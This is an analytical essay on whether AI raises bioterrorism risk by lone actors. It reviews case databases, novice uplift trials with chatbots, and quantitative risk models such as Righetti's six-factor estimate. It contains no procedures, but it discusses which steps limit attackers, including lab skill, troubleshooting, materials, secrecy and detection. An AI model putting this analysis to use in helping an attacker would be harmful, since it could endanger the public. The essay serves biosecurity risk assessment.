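Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, searched public sources for every illicit use of biological agents in the twentieth century. The 2001 revision covers 269 alleged cases, of which Carus could confirm 180.

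| What the perpetrators did | Terrorists | Criminals | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired an agent and used it | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
| Acquired an agent only | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Showed interest | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Made a threat or staged a hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 | 137 |

Three-quarters of the confirmed cases were threats or hoaxes. Of the five terrorist groups that used an agent or tried to, only one verifiably made anybody ill. That group was the Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon, which caused an outbreak of food poisoning in 1984 to keep people from voting in a local election. About 751 people fell ill and nobody died. In one of the criminal cases, a Japanese doctor infected at least 66 people before his arrest in 1966.

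The catalogue probably misses some successful crimes. Several murderers chose a biological agent because they hoped the death would look natural, and any murder that did look natural would have gone unrecorded. The catalogue is also of little use for studying trends, since 153 of the 180 cases come from the 1990s, when hoaxes were popular.

*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a newer database from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. It covers 593 plots and attacks between 1990 and 2024 that involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, most of them ideologically motivated. Of the 284 that reached an attack or an attempt, 28 used a biological agent. Individuals were behind 14 percent of all 593 events, and small independent cells were behind another 8 percent. If individuals had the same share of the 28 biological cases, they were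 behind about four attacks or attempts in 35 years.

An earlier version of the data can be used to compare lone actors with organisations, although it groups lone actors with unaffiliated cells. START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* reports that lone actors and cells accounted for 14 percent of 458 events from 1990 to 2011. About 51 percent of their events became attacks, compared with 42 percent for formal organisations. That gap could easily be chance, because lone actors and cells accounted for only about 64 events.

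*An Army of One* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2014) found that lone actors and cells had cruder, smaller and less frequent plots than organisations did, and that they largely fitted their ambitions to their capabilities. Schuurman and colleagues suspected the same of lone attackers in general. The low ambitions seen in past cases could therefore rise with capability.

### How many people want to?

The main evidence that motivation is what limits biological attacks is that people with the skills almost never carry them out. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article based on interviews with researchers. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told the magazine that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use a biological weapon.

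Few people who want to attack others seem to want to commit mass murder with a biological agent. Carus could establish the aim in about half of the confirmed cases. Most of those perpetrators wanted to frighten people, extort money or murder a particular person, and only three or four cases involved a plan for mass murder.

Olvera interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* and concluded that biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker can't control when a disease spreads or whom it reaches, and a gun or a bomb is cheaper and more predictable for almost any practical goal. Biological weapons also do badly on Clarke and Newman's list of what attracts terrorists to a weapon, because they aren't reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated or safe for the user. Olvera adds that AI makes the alternatives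 easier too, so it doesn't necessarily make biological weapons more attractive by comparison.

This is convincing for attackers with ordinary political goals, but less so for someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't care who they are. Carus describes a small American group, formed by two men in the 1970s, that hoped to kill most of the human race and start again. Police in Chicago arrested the ringleaders. Also, a person who rejects biological weapons as "unreliable" or "complicated" is objecting to their difficulty, and might reconsider if AI made them easier.

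The rarity of attacks by biologists is weaker evidence of their peacefulness than it looks, because there aren't many biologists. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated for Olvera that 6,000 to 10,000 people in American universities have the resources to misuse the genome of a virus, and perhaps up to three times as many if the private sector is included. In 2025 lone actors completed 12 terrorist attacks in the EU, or one for every 37 million people. At that rate, 20,000 people, to take a round figure, would produce an attack of any kind about once in 1,900 years. We would therefore expect decades without an attack by a biologist even if biologists were no more peaceful than anyone else.

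The same arithmetic gives one attack every two years if 20 million people have the skill. Both figures are too high, because they assume that every attacker able to use a biological weapon would choose one. But they show why a very low rate of motivation gives less protection as the number of capable people grows.

### How hard is the laboratory work?

Carus found 36 cases in which the perpetrators had no known scientific or medical training. They acquired an agent in only six of these and used it in one, a prisoner's murder of a guard. Carus concludes that some people have wanted to cause mass casualties but lacked the capability. These figures probably exaggerate how hard it is to acquire an agent, though, because many of these people weren't really trying to get one. Eight of the cases, for example, were extortion plots, which require only a believable threat.

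The best-known explanation for such failures is a lack of tacit knowledge. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that the expertise behind biological weapons is held by experienced people and the teams they work in, and that it is hard to pass on in documents. A lone actor has no such team, and even well-funded programmes struggled when they couldn't keep theirs together.

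Writing for SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks and how to follow a procedure reliably in weeks or months, but needs years to learn how to diagnose undocumented failures. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but think that some forms of misuse may not require it.

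The disagreement is therefore about which skills an attacker would need. AI can help with diagnosing failures, one of the slowest of these skills to learn. By early 2025, one of OpenAI's models outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

### A rich cult and a lone insider

Two historical cases help distinguish between the explanations better than the totals do. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult of the 1990s, had money, a wish to kill large numbers of people and members with scientific training, including some in microbiology. Carus writes that its resources were comparable to those of some governments. The cult tried to carry out biological attacks, but Carus found no evidence that it had produced a pathogen or toxin. It turned to a chemical weapon, and its 1995 attack on the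 Tokyo subway killed 14 people. Transformer suggests that better planning could have raised the death toll into the hundreds.

Aum had the motivation for a biological attack. It also had the opportunity, since it had its own premises and foreign intelligence services ignored it. Its failure therefore points to a lack of capability, which makes Aum the strongest single case for skill as the constraint. The case also shows displacement, because the cult switched to another weapon when the first one failed.

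The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and remain the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history. The FBI attributed them to a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. Some outside experts have questioned whether the evidence was conclusive. If the FBI was right, one person with the relevant skill carried out a deadly biological attack, which a wealthy organisation had failed to do.

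But besides skill, the scientist's job gave him materials, equipment and a good reason to be in a laboratory at night. Comparing him with Aum therefore can't show how far an equally skilled outsider would have got. His case does fit Binder's finding that sophisticated biological cases are extremely uncommon and limited to criminal activity by insiders. It also suggests that motivation matters, since thousands of other scientists had similar access and harmed nobody.

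### Materials and secrecy

Olvera's second expert, Michael Montague, started with a larger pool than Sharkey, 400,000 to 700,000 people, and narrowed it to 40 to 70. He assumed that a tenth of the people in the starting pool have the know-how for the hardest step, that a tenth of laboratories have the right equipment, and that one person in a hundred could work unsupervised for the hundreds of days the project would take.

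$$400{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{100} = 40$$

Requiring know-how reduces the total by a factor of ten, while requiring equipment and privacy together reduces it by a factor of a thousand. On these figures, opportunity is a much bigger obstacle than skill for people who already work in biology. But the figures are guesses, and Sharkey and Montague disagreed about whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night. If one person in ten could work undetected, Montague's estimate would be 400 to 700.

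Past cases give mixed evidence on how well guardians work. Police caught the Chicago group in time, but investigators learned of the Rajneeshees' programme only when the cult collapsed. Carus thinks hiding a biological weapons programme is easy. But the Rajneeshees and Aum both had loyal members and private land or buildings, whereas a lone actor has to find the space, buy the equipment and explain it to the neighbours. Some suppliers also screen orders for synthetic DNA, which adds a guardian at one step in the crime script.

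### A trial with 153 beginners

The most direct test of whether AI can replace laboratory skill is a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus, using a harmless virus.

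Seventy-seven of the participants, chosen at random, could use AI systems as well as the internet. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The AI group could choose among the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, after its release in August, GPT-5. The developers' filters against dangerous biology questions were off, so refusals can't explain the result.

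| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The uplift ratio for the main outcome is 0.79, meaning that people with AI did slightly worse than people without it, but the difference is well within chance (P = 0.759). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

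The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, finished the easiest core task about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI improved performance on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used AI more did no better than those who used it less, and AI users lost some of their faith in it over the weeks.

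As in other uplift experiments, the researchers supplied the motivation and the opportunity. They paid the participants and gave them a fully equipped and stocked laboratory. The participants did not have to buy anything, hide their work or combine the separate tasks into one project, so far fewer beginners could carry out an attack than could complete the tasks in the laboratory.

About one beginner in 15 completed the core tasks with only the internet for guidance, so laboratory skill is a serious obstacle but does not stop everyone. If a million people tried the tasks under the same generous conditions, tens of thousands would complete them. Far fewer people have tried, and very few of those who wanted to would have had such a laboratory, so the trial also supports the explanations based on motivation and opportunity.

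It also complicates the argument over tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group completed the easiest core task, even though it depends on handling and judging living cells, which people usually learn from a mentor. That supports Jia and colleagues. But experts expected beginners to do much better overall. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. The median virologist expected 30 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Experienced laboratory workers may have forgotten how hard the work was at first, so SecureBio's estimates also call for some caution.

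### Was it the beginners or the AI?

The 2025 result is less reassuring than it first appears, because many of the failures came from bad plans rather than poor lab skills. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the hardest tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them, about 21 percent, finished, so hands-on work looked like the bottleneck. But the notebooks showed that many had asked for both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29, or 41 percent, finished.

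Bad advice therefore caused some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and give better answers to badly worded questions. The 41 percent figure may slightly overstate the beginners' manual skill, because those who chose correctly were probably the more able ones. Even so, this is good evidence that part of what looked like a lack of tacit knowledge was a lack of correct information, which newer AI systems can supply.

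No later trial has settled how much difference that makes. The planning studies that OpenAI and RAND ran around 2024 found little or no benefit from the chatbots of the time and are now only of historical interest. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two other laboratory studies, with eight and ten participants. One found no uplift, and the other found a trend in favour of AI but was too small to confirm it.

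The effect is much clearer on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised beginners' share of correct answers from about 5 to 17 percent, an increase of about three and a half times. The paper's figure of 4.16 times as accurate is a ratio of odds. The gain is large, but beginners with AI were still wrong most of the time.

In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection reported a small trial in which beginners had to plan the reconstruction of a virus (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Ten used the company's new Beam model and ten used Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. This suggests that Beam adds little to what Kimi K3 already offers, though with ten people in each group the trial could miss a sizeable difference. Because both groups had AI, the trial can't show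 what either model adds to an ordinary search. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

Parry and colleagues also asked what a positive result would mean. Their forecasters initially put the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 percent, counting accidents as well as attacks. Told to imagine a new trial in which AI raised the success rate fivefold, from 5 to 25 percent, they raised this to 0.7 percent. A fivefold rise in capability thus roughly doubled the risk they saw. One simple way to get that answer is to suppose that a third of the risk comes from people whom AI would make five times as capable, and the rest from accidents, states and experts whom it would barely affect:

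$$0.1 \times 5 + 0.2 = 0.7$$

These are medians of guesses about a very rare event, so the decomposition is only a way of seeing what the forecasters' answers imply.

### Which people would AI help most?

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, argues that uplift depends on the type of attacker. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but physical work still holds them back. Groups can act on the same information by pooling skills and equipment. Insiders are dangerous because they can get around checks that would stop an outsider. States gain least in relative terms because they are already capable, but a small improvement to a large programme could matter a great deal.

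This ranking is based on reasoning, not direct measurement. Chan and colleagues note that the existing studies are too different to compare directly, and the big laboratory trial tested only beginners. They also suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and notice bad answers. Similarly, most of the experts Transformer interviewed thought a disgruntled virology postdoc with AI was more dangerous than an untrained person with the same AI. Gounder (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that the five worrying biology cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 all involved scientists.

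An expert learns less than a novice from each AI answer but has fewer obstacles left. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success from one in a million to ten in a million, and a trained biologist's from 1 percent to 2 percent. The novice's uplift ratio is ten and the biologist's is two. But each biologist who tries adds as much expected harm as more than a thousand novices, so novices would account for most of the danger only if they outnumbered biologists by more than that, and nobody knows the actual ratio.

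Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that having a system assemble all the relevant information is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. Olvera's interviewees put more weight on the steps where AI doesn't help. Both views can be right, because even with help on some steps of a crime script, the plan is very unlikely to succeed until the last remaining hard step becomes easier too.

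Physical skill may not remain a fixed limit on what one person can do, because automation might replace some of it. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments and run the equipment themselves. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its supplies and fix some breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved no living cells. Turner points out that the work doesn't show that a novice could do anything dangerous with such a laboratory.

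### What decades without an attack can tell us

The long record without attacks does not prove that the risk is small. Suppose 45 years have passed without a mass-casualty biological attack by an individual. If such attacks happen independently at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing none in that time is $e^{-45\lambda}$. That chance falls below 5 percent only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.067, so the record rules out, with reasonable confidence, only rates higher than about one attack every 15 years.

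The larger problem is that AI may change one of the factors behind the record. The three invented examples below use the earlier model, $A = M \times c \times o$. Each gives an average of one attack per thousand years, and therefore a 96 percent chance of no attacks in 45 years.

| Why attacks are rare | People with intent per year | Share able | Share of those who get through | Attacks per 1,000 years | The same, after ability rises up to tenfold |
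|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few want to | 0.02 | 50% | 10% | 1 | 2 |
| Few are able | 20 | 0.05% | 10% | 1 | 10 |
| Few have materials and secrecy | 20 | 50% | 0.01% | 1 | 2 |

Ability has much room to rise only in the second row. Even there, the chance of another three years without an attack after the change would be 97 percent, so the absence of attacks since chatbots appeared is hardly evidence at all. Batalis similarly argues in Transformer that there have been too few biological attacks in history to tell whether knowledge was the barrier.

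Binder suggests that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about what terrorists can do than successful attacks. Aum and the Chicago group show that the number of people with intent is not negligible, which counts against the first row as a complete explanation. Aum's failure fits the second row. If AI is relaxing the constraint, the first sign may be plotters who get further than Aum did before somebody stops them.

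## How do estimates of uplift risk treat motivation and opportunity?

Uplift trials leave out motivation and opportunity, so turning a trial result into a risk estimate means estimating both. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is probably the most detailed public attempt to do this for lone attackers. Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance.

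Righetti's estimate covers individuals and groups of up to five who act without direction from an organisation or a state, so it combines lone actors with small cells. It counts only attacks with a contagious virus that kill more than 10,000 people within three years. He chose this scenario partly because so few individuals could carry out such an attack today, so AI could make a large difference. Attacks with other weapons or by better-resourced groups would add to the total.

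The model multiplies six factors. Four of them differ between trained biologists, other science graduates and everybody else, so he works out the three groups separately and adds them up:

$$\text{Expected deaths a year} = \left(\sum_g A_g L_g O_g R_g\right) \times E \times D$$

- $A$ is the number of people in group $g$ who could afford the equipment.
- $L$ is the share of them who could make the virus in a working laboratory with nobody interfering.
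- $O$ is the share of those who would also succeed outside such a laboratory, where they have to get supplies, avoid the police and release the virus.
- $R$ is the share who would put at least a month of work into such an attack in a given year.
- $E$ is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic.
- $D$ is the number of deaths if it does.

$A \times R$ corresponds to $M$, the number of people with intent, in the earlier model of attacks, $M \times c \times o$. $L$ corresponds to $c$, the share who are able, and $O$ to $o$, the share who get through.

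### What the model gives before and after AI

Righetti then supposes that AI systems pass two tests. In a three-month laboratory trial, they raise the share of science graduates who can produce a virus by ten percentage points, compared with a group that has the internet and AI systems from 2023. In a second trial, they help graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts grades as satisfactory. The 2025 laboratory trial found no such gain in virus production, and no later trial has settled whether newer systems would produce one.

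The table gives his central inputs, and an arrow marks each one he changes after the tests. The last column gives his own rating of the evidence.

| Input | Trained biologists | Other science graduates | Everybody else | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the money ($A$) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | High |
| Able to do the laboratory work ($L$) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% | Low |
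| Get through in practice ($O$) | 67% | 33% | 33% | Medium |
| Attempts per million people a year ($R$) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 | Low |
| Release becomes an epidemic ($E$) | 20% | 20% | 20% | Low |
| Deaths in an epidemic ($D$) | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | High |

The original's summary table labels $O$ as the share who would "still be caught or stopped", but the text defines it as the share who succeed, and gives biologists the higher figure because they can more easily pass as legitimate. The value for the other two groups is 33 percent in the summary, 26 percent in the detailed tables and 50 percent in one passage of the text.

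Righetti gave each input a range and ran 100,000 simulations. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) then read a draft and gave their own estimates. The table shows medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry it out | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
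| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| The same, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| The same, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

If AI or other tools also helped people find a more dangerous virus, Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance would rise further, to 1.3 percent, and expected deaths would rise to about 52,000.

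The reviewers' agreement is only mild support, because they had seen his figures and reasoning before answering. Their medians also hide a lot of disagreement. On several inputs, one reviewer's whole 90 percent interval was above another's.

The death figures are medians of the simulations. The averages are higher because a few runs combine high values for every input and produce enormous death tolls. If the results are roughly log-normal, as most of the inputs are, the intervals imply averages of about 8,000 deaths a year before and nearly 60,000 after. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention would normally use the average.

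### Why risk rises less than the number of capable people

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are in groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try. Multiplying the rounded inputs illustrates this. The products won't exactly match his medians, because multiplying the medians of skewed distributions doesn't generally give the median of their product, but they are close enough to be useful.

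| Version of the inputs | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.17% |
| More people are able, attempt rates unchanged | 0.8% |
| More people are able, and attempt rates double outside biology | 1.4% |

In this calculation, trained biologists' share of the capable people falls from 13 percent before AI to 3 percent afterwards, and their share of the risk falls from 70 percent to 18 percent. Science graduates from other fields become the main source of risk.

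The last row comes from a single judgement about motivation. Righetti reasons that more people will try something once they know AI makes success more likely, so he doubles the attempt rate for everyone except trained biologists. This doubling accounts for nearly half of the total increase. Without any gain in skill, the change would have added only about 0.05 percentage points.

This effect is $\varepsilon_M$ in the earlier formula, the response of intent to capability. Among science graduates, an elevenfold rise in ability goes with a doubling of attempts, which implies an $\varepsilon_M$ of about 0.3 ($\ln 2 / \ln 11$). Including the effect improves on models that omit it, but no data support 0.3 over 0 or 1. One reviewer considered raising the attempt rates but decided that this was too speculative, a point two others also raised.

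Righetti's sensitivity tests show the same interaction. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if the graduates' laboratory success rate alone rises to 10 percent, and below 33,000 if their attempt rate alone rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000.

### How often would anyone try?

The attempt rate is the hardest input to estimate, and Righetti says so. He approached it in four ways:

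- He counted past attempts to get biological weapons and judged how many of the people involved might have wanted an epidemic.
- He compared such attacks with other rare violence, including mass shootings, murder-suicides by airline pilots and plots to assassinate American presidents.
- He estimated how many Americans hold beliefs that could justify an epidemic, partly from the sizes of online forums, and multiplied by the share of other extremists who turn violent.
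- He used a survey of specialists and forecasters.

The results span a factor of five million, from 0.00002 attempts per million people a year at the low end of the estimate from beliefs to 100 per million at the high end of the survey answers. Righetti gave the survey less weight because some answers seemed absurdly high.

One of the comparisons also seems to contain a slip. In the main text, Righetti puts presidential assassination plots at 32 per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million. In the appendix, he counts 32 plots since the Second World War in an adult population averaging about 175 million. That is one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million, about a fortieth of the figure in the main text.

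The appendix's final best guess is one attempt per billion people a year, a thirtieth of the rate the model uses for science graduates. If everyone outside biology tries at the appendix's rate, and that rate still doubles after AI, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.12 to 0.3 percent. AI then multiplies the risk by about 2.4 instead of eight, even though the gain in skill is the same.

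Two rough checks suggest that the model's rates are somewhat high. Lone actors completed 12 attacks in the EU in 2025, or 0.027 per million people. At Righetti's rate for science graduates, 0.03, month-long attempts to start an epidemic would be about as common as completed lone-actor attacks of every kind. This is possible, because many attempts never become attacks, but it is surprising for a crime that hardly anyone seems to want to commit.

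The other check is to compare the number of attempts the model implies with the number on record. Multiplying $A$ by $R$ gives about 2.6 people a year worldwide, or about 80 in three decades. The database that Righetti used has 13 cases of individuals pursuing biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024, and most biological plots have aimed at much less than an epidemic.

But databases miss attempts. Righetti mentions a toxin with only about eight public cases in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told him that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it. If undercounting on that scale is normal, 80 attempts could easily have left 13 records. Police and intelligence agencies could narrow this gap by publishing anonymous counts of the plots they stop early, including how far each person got.

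It is also uncertain whether biologists are ten times as likely to try as other graduates. Righetti's reasons are that biologists know such attacks are possible and expect to succeed, and that the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was a scientist. Four reviewers argued that people with technical degrees are less prone to radicalisation, while two argued the opposite. If all three groups tried at 0.03 per million, with no doubling, the risk would rise from 0.09 to 0.86 percent. The added risk would be similar to that in the second row of the table above, but almost all of it would come from non-biologists.

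### Persistence is part of laboratory success

In the model, $L$ looks like a measure of skill, but it also depends on motivation, because someone who keeps trying for a year is likelier to succeed than someone who stops after a month. Righetti therefore estimated how quickly would-be attackers give up. His rule is that half of them drop out each time the effort doubles, the same rule that Klempner used. If $t$ is the number of months, the share of people who are still working is

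$$S(t) = t^{-k}$$

with $k = 1$ as the best guess and a range from 0.5 to 1.55. About 16 percent of those who put in a month would still be working after six months, but the range runs from about 6 to 41 percent.

This rests on a small amount of real data, including 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and 14 plots by lone attackers. At least a third of each set lasted six months. Many ended in an arrest, so they don't show how long the person would have continued. Righetti also looked at the preparations of the 119 lone actors in Gill and colleagues' dataset, and at how soon people abandon diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses. He sensibly treats these last comparisons only as checks, since a person planning mass murder may be more determined than a dieter or may have much more reason to stop.

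Righetti gives an invented example to show why dropout matters. Ten people will each work for a month, and two of them will continue for three months. One month of work gives a 10 percent chance of success and three months gives 50 percent, so the expected number of successes is

$$8 \times 0.1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 1.8$$

If AI lets everyone do three months' work in one, the expected number is $10 \times 0.5 = 5$. Nobody has become more motivated, but AI has made the eight impatient people much more dangerous.

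The survey answers fit this pattern. The median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8 percent chance of making the virus with three months of effort, 3.5 percent with six months and 7 percent with a year. After allowing for dropout, 85 percent of the graduates' expected successes came from people who worked for at least six months. To greatly increase the number of successful graduates, AI would therefore have to help those who now stop sooner.

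Criminologists could improve this part of the model more than most. They could study people whom the police or prevention programmes identified during planning, and record how long each person had worked on the plan, whether they had already stopped, and whether they stopped because of difficulty, fear or a change of heart. AI would be most likely to keep people going if they would otherwise quit because the work was too hard.

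### One number for opportunity

The factor $O$ combines everything that guardians and practical obstacles can do to hinder someone who has the skill. Righetti drew on several kinds of crime to estimate it. Ten of 48 individuals who pursued biological agents obtained one, two of 32 plots against American presidents injured their target, and 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded. These crimes differ so much that they can only indicate a plausible range for $O$, which is how he uses them.

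He also treated leakage as a sign that an attack would fail. About a quarter of lone attackers revealed a specific intention, so he inferred that at most about 75 percent would avoid being stopped. That limit doesn't hold, because many attackers who leak still carry out their plans, sometimes after telling people who do nothing. The model should instead use the probability that a leak reaches a guardian who acts in time.

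AI leaves $O$ unchanged in the model, although one of the two assumed tests is about operational planning. According to Righetti, this is because two effects roughly cancel. AI gives people better plans, but people who need its help to do the laboratory work are less capable on average than those who don't. The second effect is the negative correlation between new skill and later success that makes $\varepsilon_o$ negative. Allowing for it is reasonable, but nobody has measured either effect. If newly capable people outside biology were only half as likely to succeed at the later steps, the yearly risk after AI would be about 0.9 percent instead of 1.4, which would cancel most of the effect of doubling the attempts.

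Time is another link between AI and opportunity that the estimates leave out. The longer a plot lasts, the more chances guardians have to notice it. Righetti cites work by Smith and colleagues (2015) in which 80 percent of American lone attackers went more than a year between their first preparations and their arrest. If the risk of arrest were constant over time, an AI system that cut a year's work to four months would raise the share of plotters still free at the end from 80 to about 93 percent. That is a small change, but it would be larger for work that neighbours or suppliers are more likely to notice. Smith and colleagues' figures describe people whom the police eventually caught, and some of them may have done little for long stretches.

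The model also doesn't account for people who switch methods. Righetti suggests that many would-be attackers won't spend months on a virus because easier weapons exist. If AI makes those weapons easier too, more people may abandon the virus, and the attempt rate or the dropout rule should change. Subtracting the deaths an attacker would have caused with another weapon hardly changes the estimate of added harm. Someone who would otherwise have killed two people with a gun adds almost as much expected harm by starting an epidemic as someone who would have attacked nobody. Research on displacement would therefore help most in estimating how many people choose the difficult method and how many return to a simple one after failing.

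### How other estimates divide the problem

Williams and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 specialists and 22 forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which supplied several of Righetti's inputs and also estimated the total risk. The median specialist put the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent a year. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI reached several hypothetical levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on troubleshooting questions.

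The survey's fivefold rise and Righetti's sevenfold rise are estimates of different risks. The survey includes accidents and attacks by states and large groups, and it counts only epidemics that kill at least ten times as many people as Righetti's minimum. The two figures are similar partly because Righetti used the survey respondents' answers on persistence, laboratory success and attempts.

A total of this kind doesn't show what each respondent assumed about motivation and opportunity. Two specialists can both answer 1.5 percent when one expects many incompetent attempts and the other expects a single attempt by an expert. They would then disagree, without knowing it, about which safeguard to buy.

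The follow-up survey by Parry and colleagues is a better test of the model because respondents were reacting to a specific trial result, a fivefold uplift, which roughly doubled their estimates of the risk. With Righetti's rounded inputs, the model gives a similar increase, 2.2 times, if ability rises fivefold outside biology and nothing else changes. Parry and colleagues also found that forecasts moved closer together after respondents saw the 2025 trial and one another's answers. The new evidence may have caused this, or respondents may not have wanted to stand out.

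Older forecasts differed more visibly. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converted forecasts about engineered pathogens that kill more than 1 percent of humanity into yearly rates. The superforecasters' answers implied a risk of 0.04 percent a year up to 2030 and 0.06 percent a year for the following two decades. The specialists' answers differed substantially from these.

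Models of cybercrime also have to include repeated attempts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack using four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. They had nine experts predict how each factor would change for one kind of attack as AI systems scored higher on tests of hacking skill, and used language models playing the part of experts for the other eight.

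In seven of the nine cases, modelled risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. No single factor explained most of the increase. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But it also means the greatest uncertainty is about how people will behave, which tests of an AI system's skill can't measure. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

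In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) considered armed groups and other non-state actors in smaller wars, not lone actors specifically. They split the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into attempt rate, success rate and severity, and judged only whether each would rise, without giving exact numbers. They thought AI-assisted planning was likely to increase attempts and successes, but called an increase in severity only "a realistic possibility" because carrying out an attack would remain difficult. Even a "likely" increase may be tiny, since their probabilities describe only the direction of change.

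The four estimates use similar words for different things, as the table shows.

| Estimate | Where motivation enters | Where opportunity enters |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Attempt rate, and persistence within laboratory success | One success rate, which AI doesn't change |
| Williams and colleagues, total risk | Each respondent's overall judgement | Each respondent's overall judgement |
| Murray and colleagues | Number of attackers and attempts by each | Mostly the chance of success |
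| Kempkey and colleagues | Attempt rate | Success rate |

Kempkey and colleagues define the attempt rate more broadly than Righetti does, so that AI raises it partly by making more people capable. Righetti counts that gain in capability under laboratory success and uses the attempt rate only for willingness. Applying Kempkey and colleagues' increase to Righetti's attempt rate would therefore count the same new attackers twice.

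### Should anyone put numbers on attacks this rare?

The most basic objection is that nobody can check the forecasters' answers. If AI passes Righetti's two tests and the world then goes ten years without such an epidemic, that would be only weak evidence for the lower figure. The chance of such a decade is about 90 percent if the yearly risk is 1.05 percent and about 98.5 percent if it is still 0.15 percent. It would take about 330 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. Forecasters therefore won't get the feedback on their errors that usually helps them improve.

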